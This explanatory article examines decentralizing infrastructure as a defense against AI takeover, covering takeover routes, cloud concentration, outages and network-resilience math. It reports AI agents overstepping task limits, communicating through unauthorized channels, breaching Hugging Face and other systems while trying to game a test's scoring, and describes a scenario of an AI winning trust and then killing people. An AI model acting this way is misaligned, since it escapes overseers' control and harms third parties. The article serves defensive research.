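# Decentralizing infrastructure as a defense against AI takeover

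## What does it mean to decentralize infrastructure against an AI takeover?

Proposals to decentralize infrastructure as a defense against AI takeover draw on AI safety, computer security and energy engineering. They share the premise that a society would be harder for a hostile AI to capture if many separate parties, rather than a few hubs, controlled its power, software, communications and supplies. Some concern hardware, such as small generators and batteries near the homes they supply. Others concern software that keeps working without a company's server, or rules for running a hospital or a waterworks when its networks are down. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, addresses part of this topic in d/acc, his program for speeding up defensive technologies that do not concentrate power.

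### Takeover, rogue AI and control points

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control, against human wishes, over the decisions and resources that determine humanity's future. A rogue AI is an AI system that operates outside anyone's control and works against attempts to stop it. It could run for months on rented servers and do serious damage without coming close to a takeover.

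Much of the literature uses a wider term, "loss of control". In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) apply it to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They focus on active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people who oversee it. In passive loss of control, people gradually lose control by relying on AI for too many decisions. Decentralizing infrastructure is mainly a defense against the active kind, and experts disagree about whether that will ever happen. Some consider even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behavior in time.

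According to Bengio and colleagues, such a scenario requires an AI system with the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. Decentralization addresses only opportunity, which depends on how critical the systems within the AI's reach are (a power grid, a payment network, a cloud platform), what channels the AI has into them, and what it has permission to do there. The proposals therefore matter most when the other defenses have already failed and a system with both the capability and the propensity is loose.

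In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) say that writers on the subject seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If an AI wrecked a country's grid and payment system but ran neither afterwards, the population could still lose the ability to reliably get food. Infrastructure therefore has to resist capture and also be resilient, meaning able to keep essential functions going during a shock and recover afterwards. Protecting a system against capture doesn't necessarily make it more resilient. For example, a water utility that disconnects its remote-control link becomes harder to command from a distance, but its pumps stop just as quickly when the electricity fails.

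"Infrastructure" here means the systems on which most other activity depends: electricity, water, communications, payments, the supply of food and medicine, and now cloud computing and the channels that deliver software updates. A control point is a place, organization, account or piece of software from which someone can command or disable many other systems. Examples include an administrator's login at a grid operator and the server from which a manufacturer updates its devices. Control points let a small staff balance a national grid or repair a flaw in a million devices overnight, but an intruder who takes one over gains the same power over those systems.

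### Many sites, many deciders, many designs

Decentralization, or dispersion, means spreading control over a system among many parties that can act without one another. People use the word for several different properties, and confusing them has consequences for security. In *Defining Decentralization*, Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026) find that computer science has no universally accepted definition of the term after more than half a century of use. Their running example is federated learning, in which many devices train an AI model on their own data and send the results to a central server, which combines them. Its developers commonly call it decentralized because the data stay on the devices. But every device depends on the central server, so anyone who corrupts that server corrupts the whole system.

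In 2017, Buterin proposed an influential distinction between three dimensions of decentralization. *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (Axelsen, Jensen and Ross, 2022) summarizes them as architectural (how many computers make up the system), political (how many people or organizations control those computers) and logical (how far the system's interface and data structures form a single whole). A public blockchain may run on thousands of computers with many owners, but it is logically centralized because they all maintain one shared ledger. *The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, from the venture capital firm a16z, objects that "decentralized" should be used only in the political sense. It argues that computer science already has better terms for the architectural sense, such as "redundant" and "fault tolerant", and that people who call a network too centralized fear concentrated power.

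That objection is right about what people usually mean, but it would leave a gap in a defense against attack. Buterin's scheme needs a small adjustment too, since whether a system looks like one object matters less to an attacker than whether its parts share the same weaknesses. For infrastructure the useful distinction is between many sites, many deciders and many designs:

- Many sites means that the equipment stands in many places. This protects against a flood, a bomb or a local power cut.
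- Many deciders means that separate owners or operators can each refuse an order. A stolen password, a bribe or a threat then delivers only one of them.
- Many designs means that the parts run different hardware and software, so that a method of breaking into one does not automatically open the rest.

Distance hardly hinders an attacker that works mainly through networks. Attacking a thousand identical machines in a thousand towns may take little more effort than attacking a thousand in one building. Spreading infrastructure across many sites is therefore probably the least useful kind of dispersion against an AI, although it is the easiest to see and count.

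Ovezik, Karakostas and Kiayias (2022), in *SoK*, take the separation further for blockchains and measure eight layers separately, including hardware, software, governance and geography. A system can fail their "Minimum Decentralization Test" because of a single problematic layer, however well it does on the others. An attacker can likewise target only the most concentrated layer.

Rooftop solar power in Europe is spread across many homes and owners, but control over it can still be centralized. Each installation needs an inverter, which turns the direct current from the panels into the alternating current that homes and the grid use. The International Energy Agency's commentary *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) describes inverters as control points. Modern inverters usually connect to the internet, and an intruder can change how they behave by exploiting a weak password, a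 back door installed at the factory or a malicious software update. Breaking into one inverter gives control of only one roof's installation. But small installations also connect to cloud servers run by manufacturers, installers or service providers, and a single command sent from such a server can reach every installation connected to it.

*New report* (2025), from the solar trade association SolarPower Europe, summarizes a risk assessment by the consultancy DNV, which found that a targeted compromise of 3 gigawatts of generating capacity could have significant implications for Europe's grid. More than a dozen manufacturers, Western and non-Western, control significantly more than that. At 5 kilowatts a roof, 3 gigawatts is 600,000 roofs, too many for an attacker to break into one at a time. The industry paid for the assessment, but a finding that its own technology carries three critical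 risks does little to promote it. DNV also judged rooftop systems, which have the most sites and owners, less secure than large solar farms, because experienced utilities often run the large farms and stricter EU rules apply to them.

The number of parties that control European rooftop solar depends on what is counted. The systems have millions of owners, but at most a few dozen manufacturers have remote access to most of them. Someone worried about governments pressuring their own companies would count countries. China had about 80% of the world's inverter manufacturing capacity in 2025, according to the IEA, though capacity to build inverters is only a rough guide to the power to command installed ones. Szeląg and colleagues would say that each count uses a different "anchor", such as ownership or authority, and that a claim of decentralization means little until someone names the anchor.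 Control can also be more spread out than the hardware, and they point to cryptocurrency computers that sit together in one data center or cloud region.

### The Spanish conquest as a precedent

The Spanish conquest of the Americas suggests an argument for dispersion, which is that a conqueror needs a center to seize. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519, took the Aztec emperor Moctezuma hostage in his own capital, and held the city by late summer 1521. Francisco Pizarro landed in Peru in May 1532, and by the end of 1533 he had captured and executed the Inca ruler Atahualpa and occupied Cuzco. Peoples outside the empires lasted far longer. The Chichimeca, nomadic bands in northern Mexico, fought the Spanish for about forty years. The Itza Maya stayed independent until 1697, and the Mapuche of southern Chile until the 1880s. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*,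 a textbook chapter, says the well-organized empires were more vulnerable to wholesale takeover than fragmented groups like the Maya.

The historical record supports that lesson only loosely. After seizing Moctezuma, the Spaniards still had to flee the city with heavy losses, and they returned with about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and 75,000 native warriors to fight a population that smallpox had devastated. In Peru, civil war and an epidemic had weakened the Incas before Pizarro arrived. Fragmentation also helped Cortés raise an army, since his first great ally was Tlaxcala, the most powerful of the independent enclaves that, according to Macmillan's *The Fall of the Aztecs*, were scattered through the Aztec empire. The Itza were protected by forest and distance and had little gold or silver to attract invaders, but they did have a capital, and they lost their independence when it fell. Better-equipped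 states eventually defeated most dispersed peoples, including the Mapuche. Dispersion seems to have delayed defeat, though other factors account for some of the delay. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) treats the conquests as suggestive for AI, but Kokotajlo warns that he is not a historian and that the conquests prove nothing about AI.

### A test for the proposals

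The word "decentralized" and the historical record settle little, so each proposal has to be judged on whether it increases the number of independent things an attacker must defeat, what must be given up to do so, and whether it also helps the attacker.

Blockchain researchers use the Nakamoto coefficient, named after Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, to measure the smallest number of entities an attacker must compromise to control a whole system. The measure can be applied loosely to European solar power, with serious disruption in place of full control. If each of DNV's dozen manufacturers can reach more than 3 gigawatts, the coefficient is 1, because compromising any one of them is enough. The other eleven or more are alternative ways in. Adding another manufacturer of the same size would give the attacker one more option, whereas splitting the market so finely that none of them reached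 3 gigawatts would force the attacker to compromise several.

Szeląg and colleagues point out that the coefficient counts entities but ignores the dependencies between them. Ten companies that all rent from one cloud provider still count as ten. This is why the question is about *independent* things, and why the danger to watch for is common-mode failure, in which one cause, such as a shared software flaw, disables many supposedly separate components together.

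The European Commission has restricted EU funding for solar, wind and storage projects that use inverters from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In September 2026 it kept to a 1 November deadline for dropping Chinese inverters despite warnings from investors and the renewable energy industry, according to Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026). The IEA estimates that an inverter from a company outside the high-risk countries adds just under 2% to the cost of a large solar project in the EU. For small systems the premium is around 3–4% with ordinary string inverters and about 20% with hybrid or microinverters. Switching from Chinese to European suppliers mostly changes who holds the control point. It removes one government's leverage, which may justify the cost by itself, but does little to stop an intruder who can break into any large manufacturer.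 The IEA also expects the restrictions to miss most rooftop systems. Lithuania has restricted remote control itself. This addresses an AI attacker more directly because it limits access from the control point to the equipment, whoever made it.

Decentralization can also help the attacker, which is the possibility its enthusiasts are most likely to overlook. Containment, meaning the measures that stop a rogue AI from operating or spreading, also relies on control points, because someone has to be able to shut down a data center, revoke an account or cut a network link. Ensuring that no single party can switch off a system protects it from an AI that wants to seize it, but also protects an AI already running on it from people trying to remove it.

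## Which control points could an AI seize?

Writers on AI takeover describe several routes by which an AI might gain power, each of which depends on different control points. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, complain that AI safety researchers argue a misaligned system could conceivably do large-scale damage but are vague about how. This is a fair criticism of much of the literature, and it matters here because judging whether dispersion would obstruct a route requires knowing what the AI has to get hold of. The table covers five routes that recur in published scenarios.

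| Route | Control points the AI would use | Would dispersing infrastructure obstruct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking shared systems | Cloud platforms, administrators' accounts, update servers, grid and water controls | Yes, if the parts have separate deciders and different designs |
| Winning the trust of a laboratory or government | The developer's data centers; officials who can grant access | Very little |
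| Biological attack | Laboratories and suppliers of made-to-order DNA | No, though it could help survivors |
| Mass persuasion | Social media feeds, search engines, popular chatbots | Only if people also use different sources and AI models |
| Gradual dependence on AI | AI models and cloud services that institutions cannot do without | Partly, if institutions keep alternatives that work |

### Five routes to takeover

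Dispersion helps most against hacking. Dubber and Lazar describe a case in which a state builds an autonomous cyber weapon and loses control of it. They expect states to aim such weapons at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening to disrupt civilian life gives them leverage over other governments. Escaped software can copy itself and keep running, whereas an escaped robot tank would soon run out of fuel and ammunition. The danger therefore doesn't depend on superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people).

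A weapon of this kind would be better for wrecking infrastructure than for using it to rule. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat the first failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards, and the loss of any realistic way to recover as separate steps. They say that each step needs its own argument and that evidence for one does not establish the others.

People may give control to an AI they trust, so it wouldn't need to break in. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others, describes an AI that wins the trust of its developer and the US government, and later kills most people with biological weapons. Other forecasters dispute how realistic the scenario is. A thousand separately owned power systems would offer little protection if every owner chose to install the same trusted AI. Dividing authority limits how much control one president or chief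 executive can hand over, but that limit depends more on constitutions and company law than on where the generators are.

Dispersion could even make a biological attack easier, since a customer refused by one DNA supplier could try another. Infrastructure matters more after an attack, when many of the people who run power stations and waterworks may be ill. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and in varied circumstances, so anyone predicting extinction has to explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere. Local power and water supplies would increase the number of places where people could survive.

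For mass persuasion, the control points are the services through which people get information. Google's Gemini chatbot had about 950 million monthly users by mid-2026, according to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026), and Google can change how it answers all of them. Running Gemini on more servers in more countries would not remove that control. Using many different services would protect the public only partly, because a persuasive AI could open accounts on all of them.

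Gradual dependence is the passive loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe, in which an AI seizes nothing. Dubber and Lazar cite Kulveit and colleagues, who consider it more likely than a superintelligence escaping all control. Sienicki and Sienicki write that handing decisions to AI does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may still have the right to decide, replacements to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Dispersed infrastructure can supply replacements, but it can't make anyone keep them. For example, many independent utilities might each hand their scheduling to an AI because others had done so.

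### Cloud computing

Either hacking or gradual dependence could give an AI control of the cloud, where a few companies rent out the computers on which other organizations run their software. Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) reports that Amazon took 28% of spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft 20% and Google 15%, for a total of 63%. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) puts their combined share of this spending at 67%, but in Synergy's release that figure covers only the public cloud, which excludes private clouds that providers host for particular customers.

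The three have since lost a little market share. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports Synergy's next figures as 26%, 19% and 16%. That totals 61%, down from 63% in the same quarter a year earlier, as reported in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Newcomers such as CoreWeave are growing quickly, and SpaceX reached about 3% in the year it launched its cloud service. AI services now account for around a third of the market, so the decline probably comes more from new AI work than from banks and hospitals leaving Amazon. Spending is also a rough measure of control, because a dollar spent on generating videos counts as much as a dollar spent on running a payment system.

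On these figures, an attacker would have to compromise three companies to control most of the market, but it could do serious harm with much less. On October 19, 2025, software at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, blanked one address record at its Northern Virginia sites. Other computers used this record to find DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours, from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time to 2:20 p.m. the next day, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

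AWS had built redundancy into the software that failed by running three independent copies of the program that updates these addresses, each in a separate zone. One copy fell behind and wrote an outdated plan over a newer one. Another copy, which was clearing away old plans, then deleted the outdated plan, which left the address blank and blocked further automatic updates. This failure required at least two copies, and keeping them in separate zones didn't prevent it because they ran the same program and worked on the same record.

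Engineers restored the record in under three hours, but knock-on failures prolonged the outage. In one of them, a backlog overwhelmed a system that manages AWS's servers, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering it. For about an hour and a half, customers worldwide also could not use one common type of login to run queries in Redshift, an AWS service for analyzing data, because a defect made it depend on a system in Virginia.

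During an Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage, Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, received more than 11 million reports of problems at over 2,500 companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Amazon Cloud Outage Takes Down Many Online Services Around the World*. Users had trouble with Snapchat, the online broker Robinhood and the McDonald's app. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the encrypted messenger Signal was also down for hours. Signal's encryption prevents AWS from reading messages, but Signal can't deliver them when the servers are unreachable.

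Spreading work across regions did help. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, and Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) notes more generally that applications built to run across several zones or regions can continue through an outage. But the regions share software as well as an owner. After the outage, AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide as a precaution, and an intruder with the same authority could presumably make a harmful change just as widely.

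The outage was an accident, and the engineers who repaired it had full control of their systems. Recovery would probably take longer if an intruder held administrators' accounts and resisted the repair. But an attacker who wanted to run the businesses that depend on AWS, not just disrupt them, would need to keep the service working and control what it did, which is harder to hide and sustain than causing an outage.

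Public services depend on these companies too. In November 2026 Microsoft's email and calendar services failed for more than 12 hours. British police forces could not receive online crime reports, and pharmacists warned of delayed prescriptions, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026). Microsoft blamed server issues and said it knew of no malicious activity. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists OpenAI among the affected users, so a company that might have to coordinate a response to a rogue AI relies on the same services. Haranas attributes the year's major outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems.

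Cloud sites have also been physically attacked. CRN reports that in March 2026, during the conflict with Iran, a drone strike set fire to an AWS site in the United Arab Emirates and another took a site in Bahrain offline. AWS urged customers in the region to back up their data or move elsewhere.

### AI models, updates, timing and chips

Businesses are also coming to depend on a few AI models. CRN reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has more than 300,000 business customers, and that Microsoft has more than 20 million paid seats for its Copilot assistant. These figures indicate how many users one company can affect by changing or withdrawing a model, though they don't measure market share. In June 2026 a database fault disrupted Gemini for about seven hours, and Google needed almost 15 hours to restore it fully. The network-monitoring firm ThousandEyes, which CRN quotes,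 says that AI services are harder to reroute than ordinary websites because they run on specialized hardware that is in short supply.

A shared model also creates a weakness that cloud figures don't show. Two banks may use different clouds and different engineers but have the same model check their code. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on shared models, infrastructure or decision processes. In the terms used for infrastructure above, the banks have separate sites and deciders, but the model gives them a common design.

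Update channels give software makers a way into equipment that other people own. Microsoft, Apple and Google supply the operating systems of most personal computers and phones. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers with one faulty update. Owners don't always know which outside companies they depend on. In February 2026 a change at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses from its network. The outage lasted six hours, and CRN reports that the affected customers probably looked for the fault in their own systems first.

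Phone networks, power grids and stock exchanges use signals from navigation satellites to keep their clocks in step. The United States runs GPS, and Europe, Russia and China run their own systems. Receivers that can use several of these systems have some protection against losing one, but GPS-only receivers do not.

The advanced chip industry is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on them. An AI that seized TSMC would gain power over the future supply of chips, which could matter a great deal over several years. It would gain almost no power over the computers running today, because TSMC doesn't control chips after they are sold.

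### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity tasks with reduced safeguards, and it says an internal research model was the main driver of the incident. The agents communicated through unauthorized channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered other organizations' systems.

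Hugging Face traced the attack's first action to July 9 and found that the intruders entered its production systems on July 11. It cut off their access on July 13. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the intruders gained administrator control over parts of the company's internal systems and could have changed its private source code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets. Developers elsewhere download those files and build on them, so tampering could have spread far beyond the company.

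Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the culprits. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first relevant activity to May, when agents used a shared store of software packages to communicate with each other. In early July, agents compromised the same store and caused an outage. OpenAI could have shut down its test at any point, but a control point doesn't help contain an AI if the people who hold it don't realize they need to use it.

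Hugging Face also had trouble getting help from commercial AI services, because their safeguards did not distinguish between investigators and attackers. Instead, it ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own hardware. This also kept the logs containing stolen credentials inside the company. It is a modest example of a locally run tool working when centrally controlled ones would not.

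OpenAI's agents had also entered other third-party environments, and in July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. One of Anthropic's models put a malicious package in a public code library, and the package ran on 15 systems. In 2025 Dubber and Lazar called fully autonomous decision-making in the final stage of an operation the weakest link in building an AI cyber weapon. That weakness looks much smaller after an intrusion that Hugging Face described as "end to end" and the work of an autonomous agent.

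None of these incidents was an attempt to control infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were looking for answers that would help them pass a test, and a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, the agents had considerable capability and, because of lax isolation, opportunity. They showed a worrying propensity to overstep the limits of a task, but no propensity to seek lasting power. The attack also does not show whether such agents could operate a power grid after entering its network, or keep control of it for months while its owners tried to remove them.

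## When does spreading out control make a system harder to capture?

Network theorists treat a system as a set of nodes, such as telephone exchanges or computers, joined by links. They work out how many nodes can fail before the rest can no longer reach one another. Reliability engineers study how likely the nodes are to fail together. For dispersion to work as a defense, the system has to stay connected after many nodes fail, and the nodes have to be unlikely to fail together.

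### Baran's distributed network

*On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964), a RAND Corporation study, compares three layouts for a network of several hundred stations that need to communicate with one another after an enemy attack. In a centralized network, every station connects only to a central hub, so destroying the hub cuts off all of them. A decentralized network, in Baran's usage, joins several of these centralized networks together, but losing a few of the hubs can still destroy communications. In a distributed network, each station connects to several neighbors, as in a grid, and no station matters much more than any other. Many people now call both of the last two layouts "decentralized", but the difference between them was what mattered most to Baran.

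Paul Baran measured a communications network's redundancy by comparing its number of links with the minimum needed to join all the stations. A network at level 1 has no spare links, and one at level 3 has three times the minimum. He then simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations, counting a station as a survivor only if it was intact and still connected to the largest surviving group. At a level of about three, even a very heavy attack cut off hardly any of the stations it didn't destroy. Adding links beyond three or four times the minimum helped little. The network withstood increasingly heavy attacks up to a certain point, then rapidly broke apart.

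This result depends on stations finding new routes themselves after the damage. When Baran instead gave each pair of stations three separate routes fixed in advance, even slightly unreliable stations caused a marked loss of communication. Spare equipment is therefore much less useful if a central office has to decide how to use it.

Baran's result also depends on each additional target requiring more resources to attack. In one of his examples, an enemy fires 2,000 weapons at 1,000 stations, two at each, and each weapon has a 50% chance of destroying its target. On average, 250 stations survive. But breaking into a thousand identical computers may take little more effort than breaking into one. Baran's analysis also concerns attackers who want to destroy stations. If an attacker wants to take them over instead, the links that help the defenders communicate may also help the attacker move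 from one station to the next.

### Hubs and breaking points

In many real networks, most nodes have a few links, while a small number of hubs have a great many. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) simulated networks of 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, with and without hubs. Removing 5% of the nodes at random from the network with hubs hardly changed the average distance between the remaining nodes, because nearly all the removed nodes had few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled that distance.

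They repeated the test on a map of the Internet at the time, which had 6,209 nodes. Losing 2.5% of them at random made no difference. When they removed the most connected nodes first, the network broke into fragments after losing about 3% of its nodes, or fewer than 200.

Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, derived a general formula for how many nodes a network can lose at random. Suppose someone follows a link to the node at its end. Well-connected nodes lie at the end of more links, so a node reached in this way has more links than the average node. The expected number is κ (kappa), the mean squared number of links divided by the mean number:

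κ = ⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩

One of these links is the one just followed, which leaves κ − 1 to continue along. If a fraction f of the nodes has gone, only (1 − f)(κ − 1) of the onward links still lead anywhere. A large connected group can exist as long as this number is above 1, so the network falls apart at

f = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

In a network wired at random with an average of four links per node, the variance in links per node equals the mean, so the mean squared number of links is 4² + 4 = 20. This gives κ = 5 and f = 75%. The network becomes much less useful before 75% of its nodes are gone. With half gone, about 80% of the surviving nodes still belong to one connected group, but with 70% gone, only about 31% do.

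The formula covers only random losses. Cohen and colleagues estimated that the Internet could lose more than 99% of its nodes at random, because its hubs make κ very large. Yet Albert and colleagues broke their map of the Internet by removing the 3% of nodes with the most connections. The extreme case is a star, where every other node connects only to the hub. For a star of 1,000 nodes, κ is 500 and the formula would give 99.8%, but removing the hub destroys the whole network. The formula assumes random wiring, so it doesn't strictly apply to a star. A network that has coped well with accidents for years may have done so because of the hubs an attacker would look for.

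The contrast between random failure and deliberate attack is better established than the exact percentages. Albert and colleagues put the breaking point for random losses in their network without hubs at 28%, but the formula gives 75% for the same average number of links. Cohen and colleagues later found, in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, that deliberate attacks cause serious harm even before the network reaches its breaking point.

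Hubs can also be missing from a map of cables and buildings. The DynamoDB address record that failed at Amazon in October 2025 was a hub because many other services depended on it. Anyone who wants to disperse a system has to map what its parts rely on, then either divide the work of the busiest nodes or make sure the rest can work without them.

### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need communications to coordinate their output, and communications equipment needs electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modeled two networks with this mutual dependence. Each node in network A needs one particular node in network B, and vice versa. When nodes in A fail, their partners in B fail too. This splits B into pieces, and any node cut off from the largest piece stops working, which takes down more nodes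 in A. The process repeats until no more nodes fail.

Two random networks linked in this way collapse when the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure falls below 2.4554 divided by the average number of links per node. With an average of four links per node, this threshold is 61%, so losing 39% of nodes at random is enough to destroy both networks, whereas one such network on its own could lose 75%. To withstand a 75% loss, each of the linked networks would need an average of nearly ten links per node.

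*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains that an interdependent pair of networks also collapses abruptly, whereas the connected group in a single network shrinks gradually to nothing as losses mount. With four links per node, about 31% of the nodes in Buldyrev and colleagues' model are still working just before the breaking point and practically none are just after it, so operators would have little warning. Hubs help protect a single network against random failure, but they don't protect an interdependent pair, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

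The model overstates how easily failures spread in some respects. Telephone exchanges have batteries, and a group of power stations cut off from the rest does not always shut down. The model also considers only random losses, so it does not cover an attacker who chooses where to start. But failures do spread this way in practice. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes how a configuration error during routine maintenance took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline worldwide in October 2021. The outage was worse because two systems that should have been able to fail separately were tightly coupled, so the error also made the company's address servers unreachable.

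This suggests that removing a dependency can protect infrastructure more than adding nodes does. A battery at a phone mast, or a valve that staff can turn by hand, stops a failure in one network from spreading to another, while adding ten masts that need the same power supply does not.

### Why counting sites misleads

All these calculations assume that the first failures are independent of each other. Baran wrote in *On Distributed Communications Networks* (1962) that the benefit of redundancy can grow exponentially, but only if disturbances affect each added element independently.

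Suppose a service runs at five sites and each has a 0.1 probability of falling to an attack. If the sites are independent, the probability that all five fall is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. Now suppose that a tenth of each site's risk comes from a cause that all five share, such as a flaw in their common software or, at solar and wind sites, the same factory password. With p for each site's risk, β for the shared fraction and n for the number of sites, the probability of losing them all is approximately

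βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that the shared cause strikes, and the second is the chance that every site falls for its own reasons. With the numbers above, their sum is 0.01 + 0.000006, or about 0.01. A shared cause that makes up only a tenth of each site's risk makes total loss a thousand times more likely.

Adding sites soon stops helping. Two sites give a probability of 0.018, three give 0.011, and both five and twenty give 0.010, because adding sites shrinks only the second term. Getting below 0.010 requires making each site more secure or making the sites less alike. The calculation also understates the risk from an intelligent attacker, because it treats β as fixed. Such an attacker would look for a shared flaw first, rather than triggering one only by chance as an accident does.

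The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 was an accident, but it shows how large the shared fraction can be. CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors customers' computers for intruders, and the company regularly sends it new descriptions of suspicious behavior. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of description had 21 fields, but the software supplied values for only 20. This did no harm while every description left the 21st field open to match anything. On July 19 the company sent out a description that used the field, which made Falcon look for a value that did not exist. Because part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. The company's tests had missed the problem because they also left the 21st field open.

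Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, under 1% of those running Windows, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The disruption was far greater than that percentage suggests because the users included hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike had about 29,000 customers, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update*. They owned their own computers and kept them in many places, but this didn't protect them because the machines all ran the same program, Falcon, and accepted the same update. Ten days later, about 99% of Falcon installations on Windows were back online.

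CrowdStrike now sends such updates to a small group of computers first, widens the group in stages, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. These changes give owners back some power to refuse updates and should catch most accidents. They would be less effective against an intruder who controlled the update server, because a malicious update could lie dormant until it had reached everyone.

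### Independent teams make the same mistakes

Using several software designs does not rule out shared flaws, even when they are built separately. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities independently wrote versions of the same missile-defense program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

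In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, they produced 48 programs that passed a screening test, then ran them on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. They traced many of the shared errors to especially difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Every agent had worked from the same specification, so changing the model or the language could not remove that common cause.

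Combining the programs still helped. Ron and colleagues tested every possible group of three, taking the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. If the failures had been independent, it would have fallen below one. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 never failed, while the rest averaged about 416 failures each, slightly worse than the average single program. Voting worked almost perfectly against a mistake that only one of the three programs contained, but it was useless when two shared the mistake. A buyer who picks three suppliers cannot easily tell which kind of group they have chosen. Random inputs are also an easier test than an attacker who searches for an input that makes two programs fail at once.

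Shared weaknesses, like that of two banks that use the same AI model to check their code, could become more common. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes a similar risk if a few AI systems write most software or defend most networks, but suggests that telling an AI to vary its work might be enough to prevent it. The coding experiment gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough, since its agents already used different models and languages.

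### The monoculture debate

Computer security experts debated these questions two decades ago. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) compared the dominance of Microsoft Windows to a farming monoculture, where one blight can destroy the whole crop. Windows then made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States. Geer and colleagues argued that redundancy protects against random faults, but not against an attack that can reach every computer with the same weakness. They cited Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that spread among Windows machines six months after a patch for the flaw it exploited became available. They wanted governments to ensure that no operating system ran on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry, which they said would solve the problem.

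Neither side was neutral. The report's publisher was a trade association that had criticized Microsoft during the US antitrust case. According to CRN's *Security Guru*, the security company @stake, which had Microsoft as a major client, fired Geer after the report came out.

The 50% rule would not prevent a large outbreak. The breaking-point formula for failing networks also applies to worms, but here the defenders want the connected group of vulnerable machines to break up. If half the machines in the random network with four links per computer run the vulnerable system, a worm could still reach about 80% of those, or 40% of all the computers. To prevent a large outbreak, no system could run on more than 25% of the machines. Computers on the Internet can contact far more than four others, so the real limit would be much lower. But a 50% cap would leave half the machines working, and a hospital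 or a grid operator might get through a crisis on half its computers.

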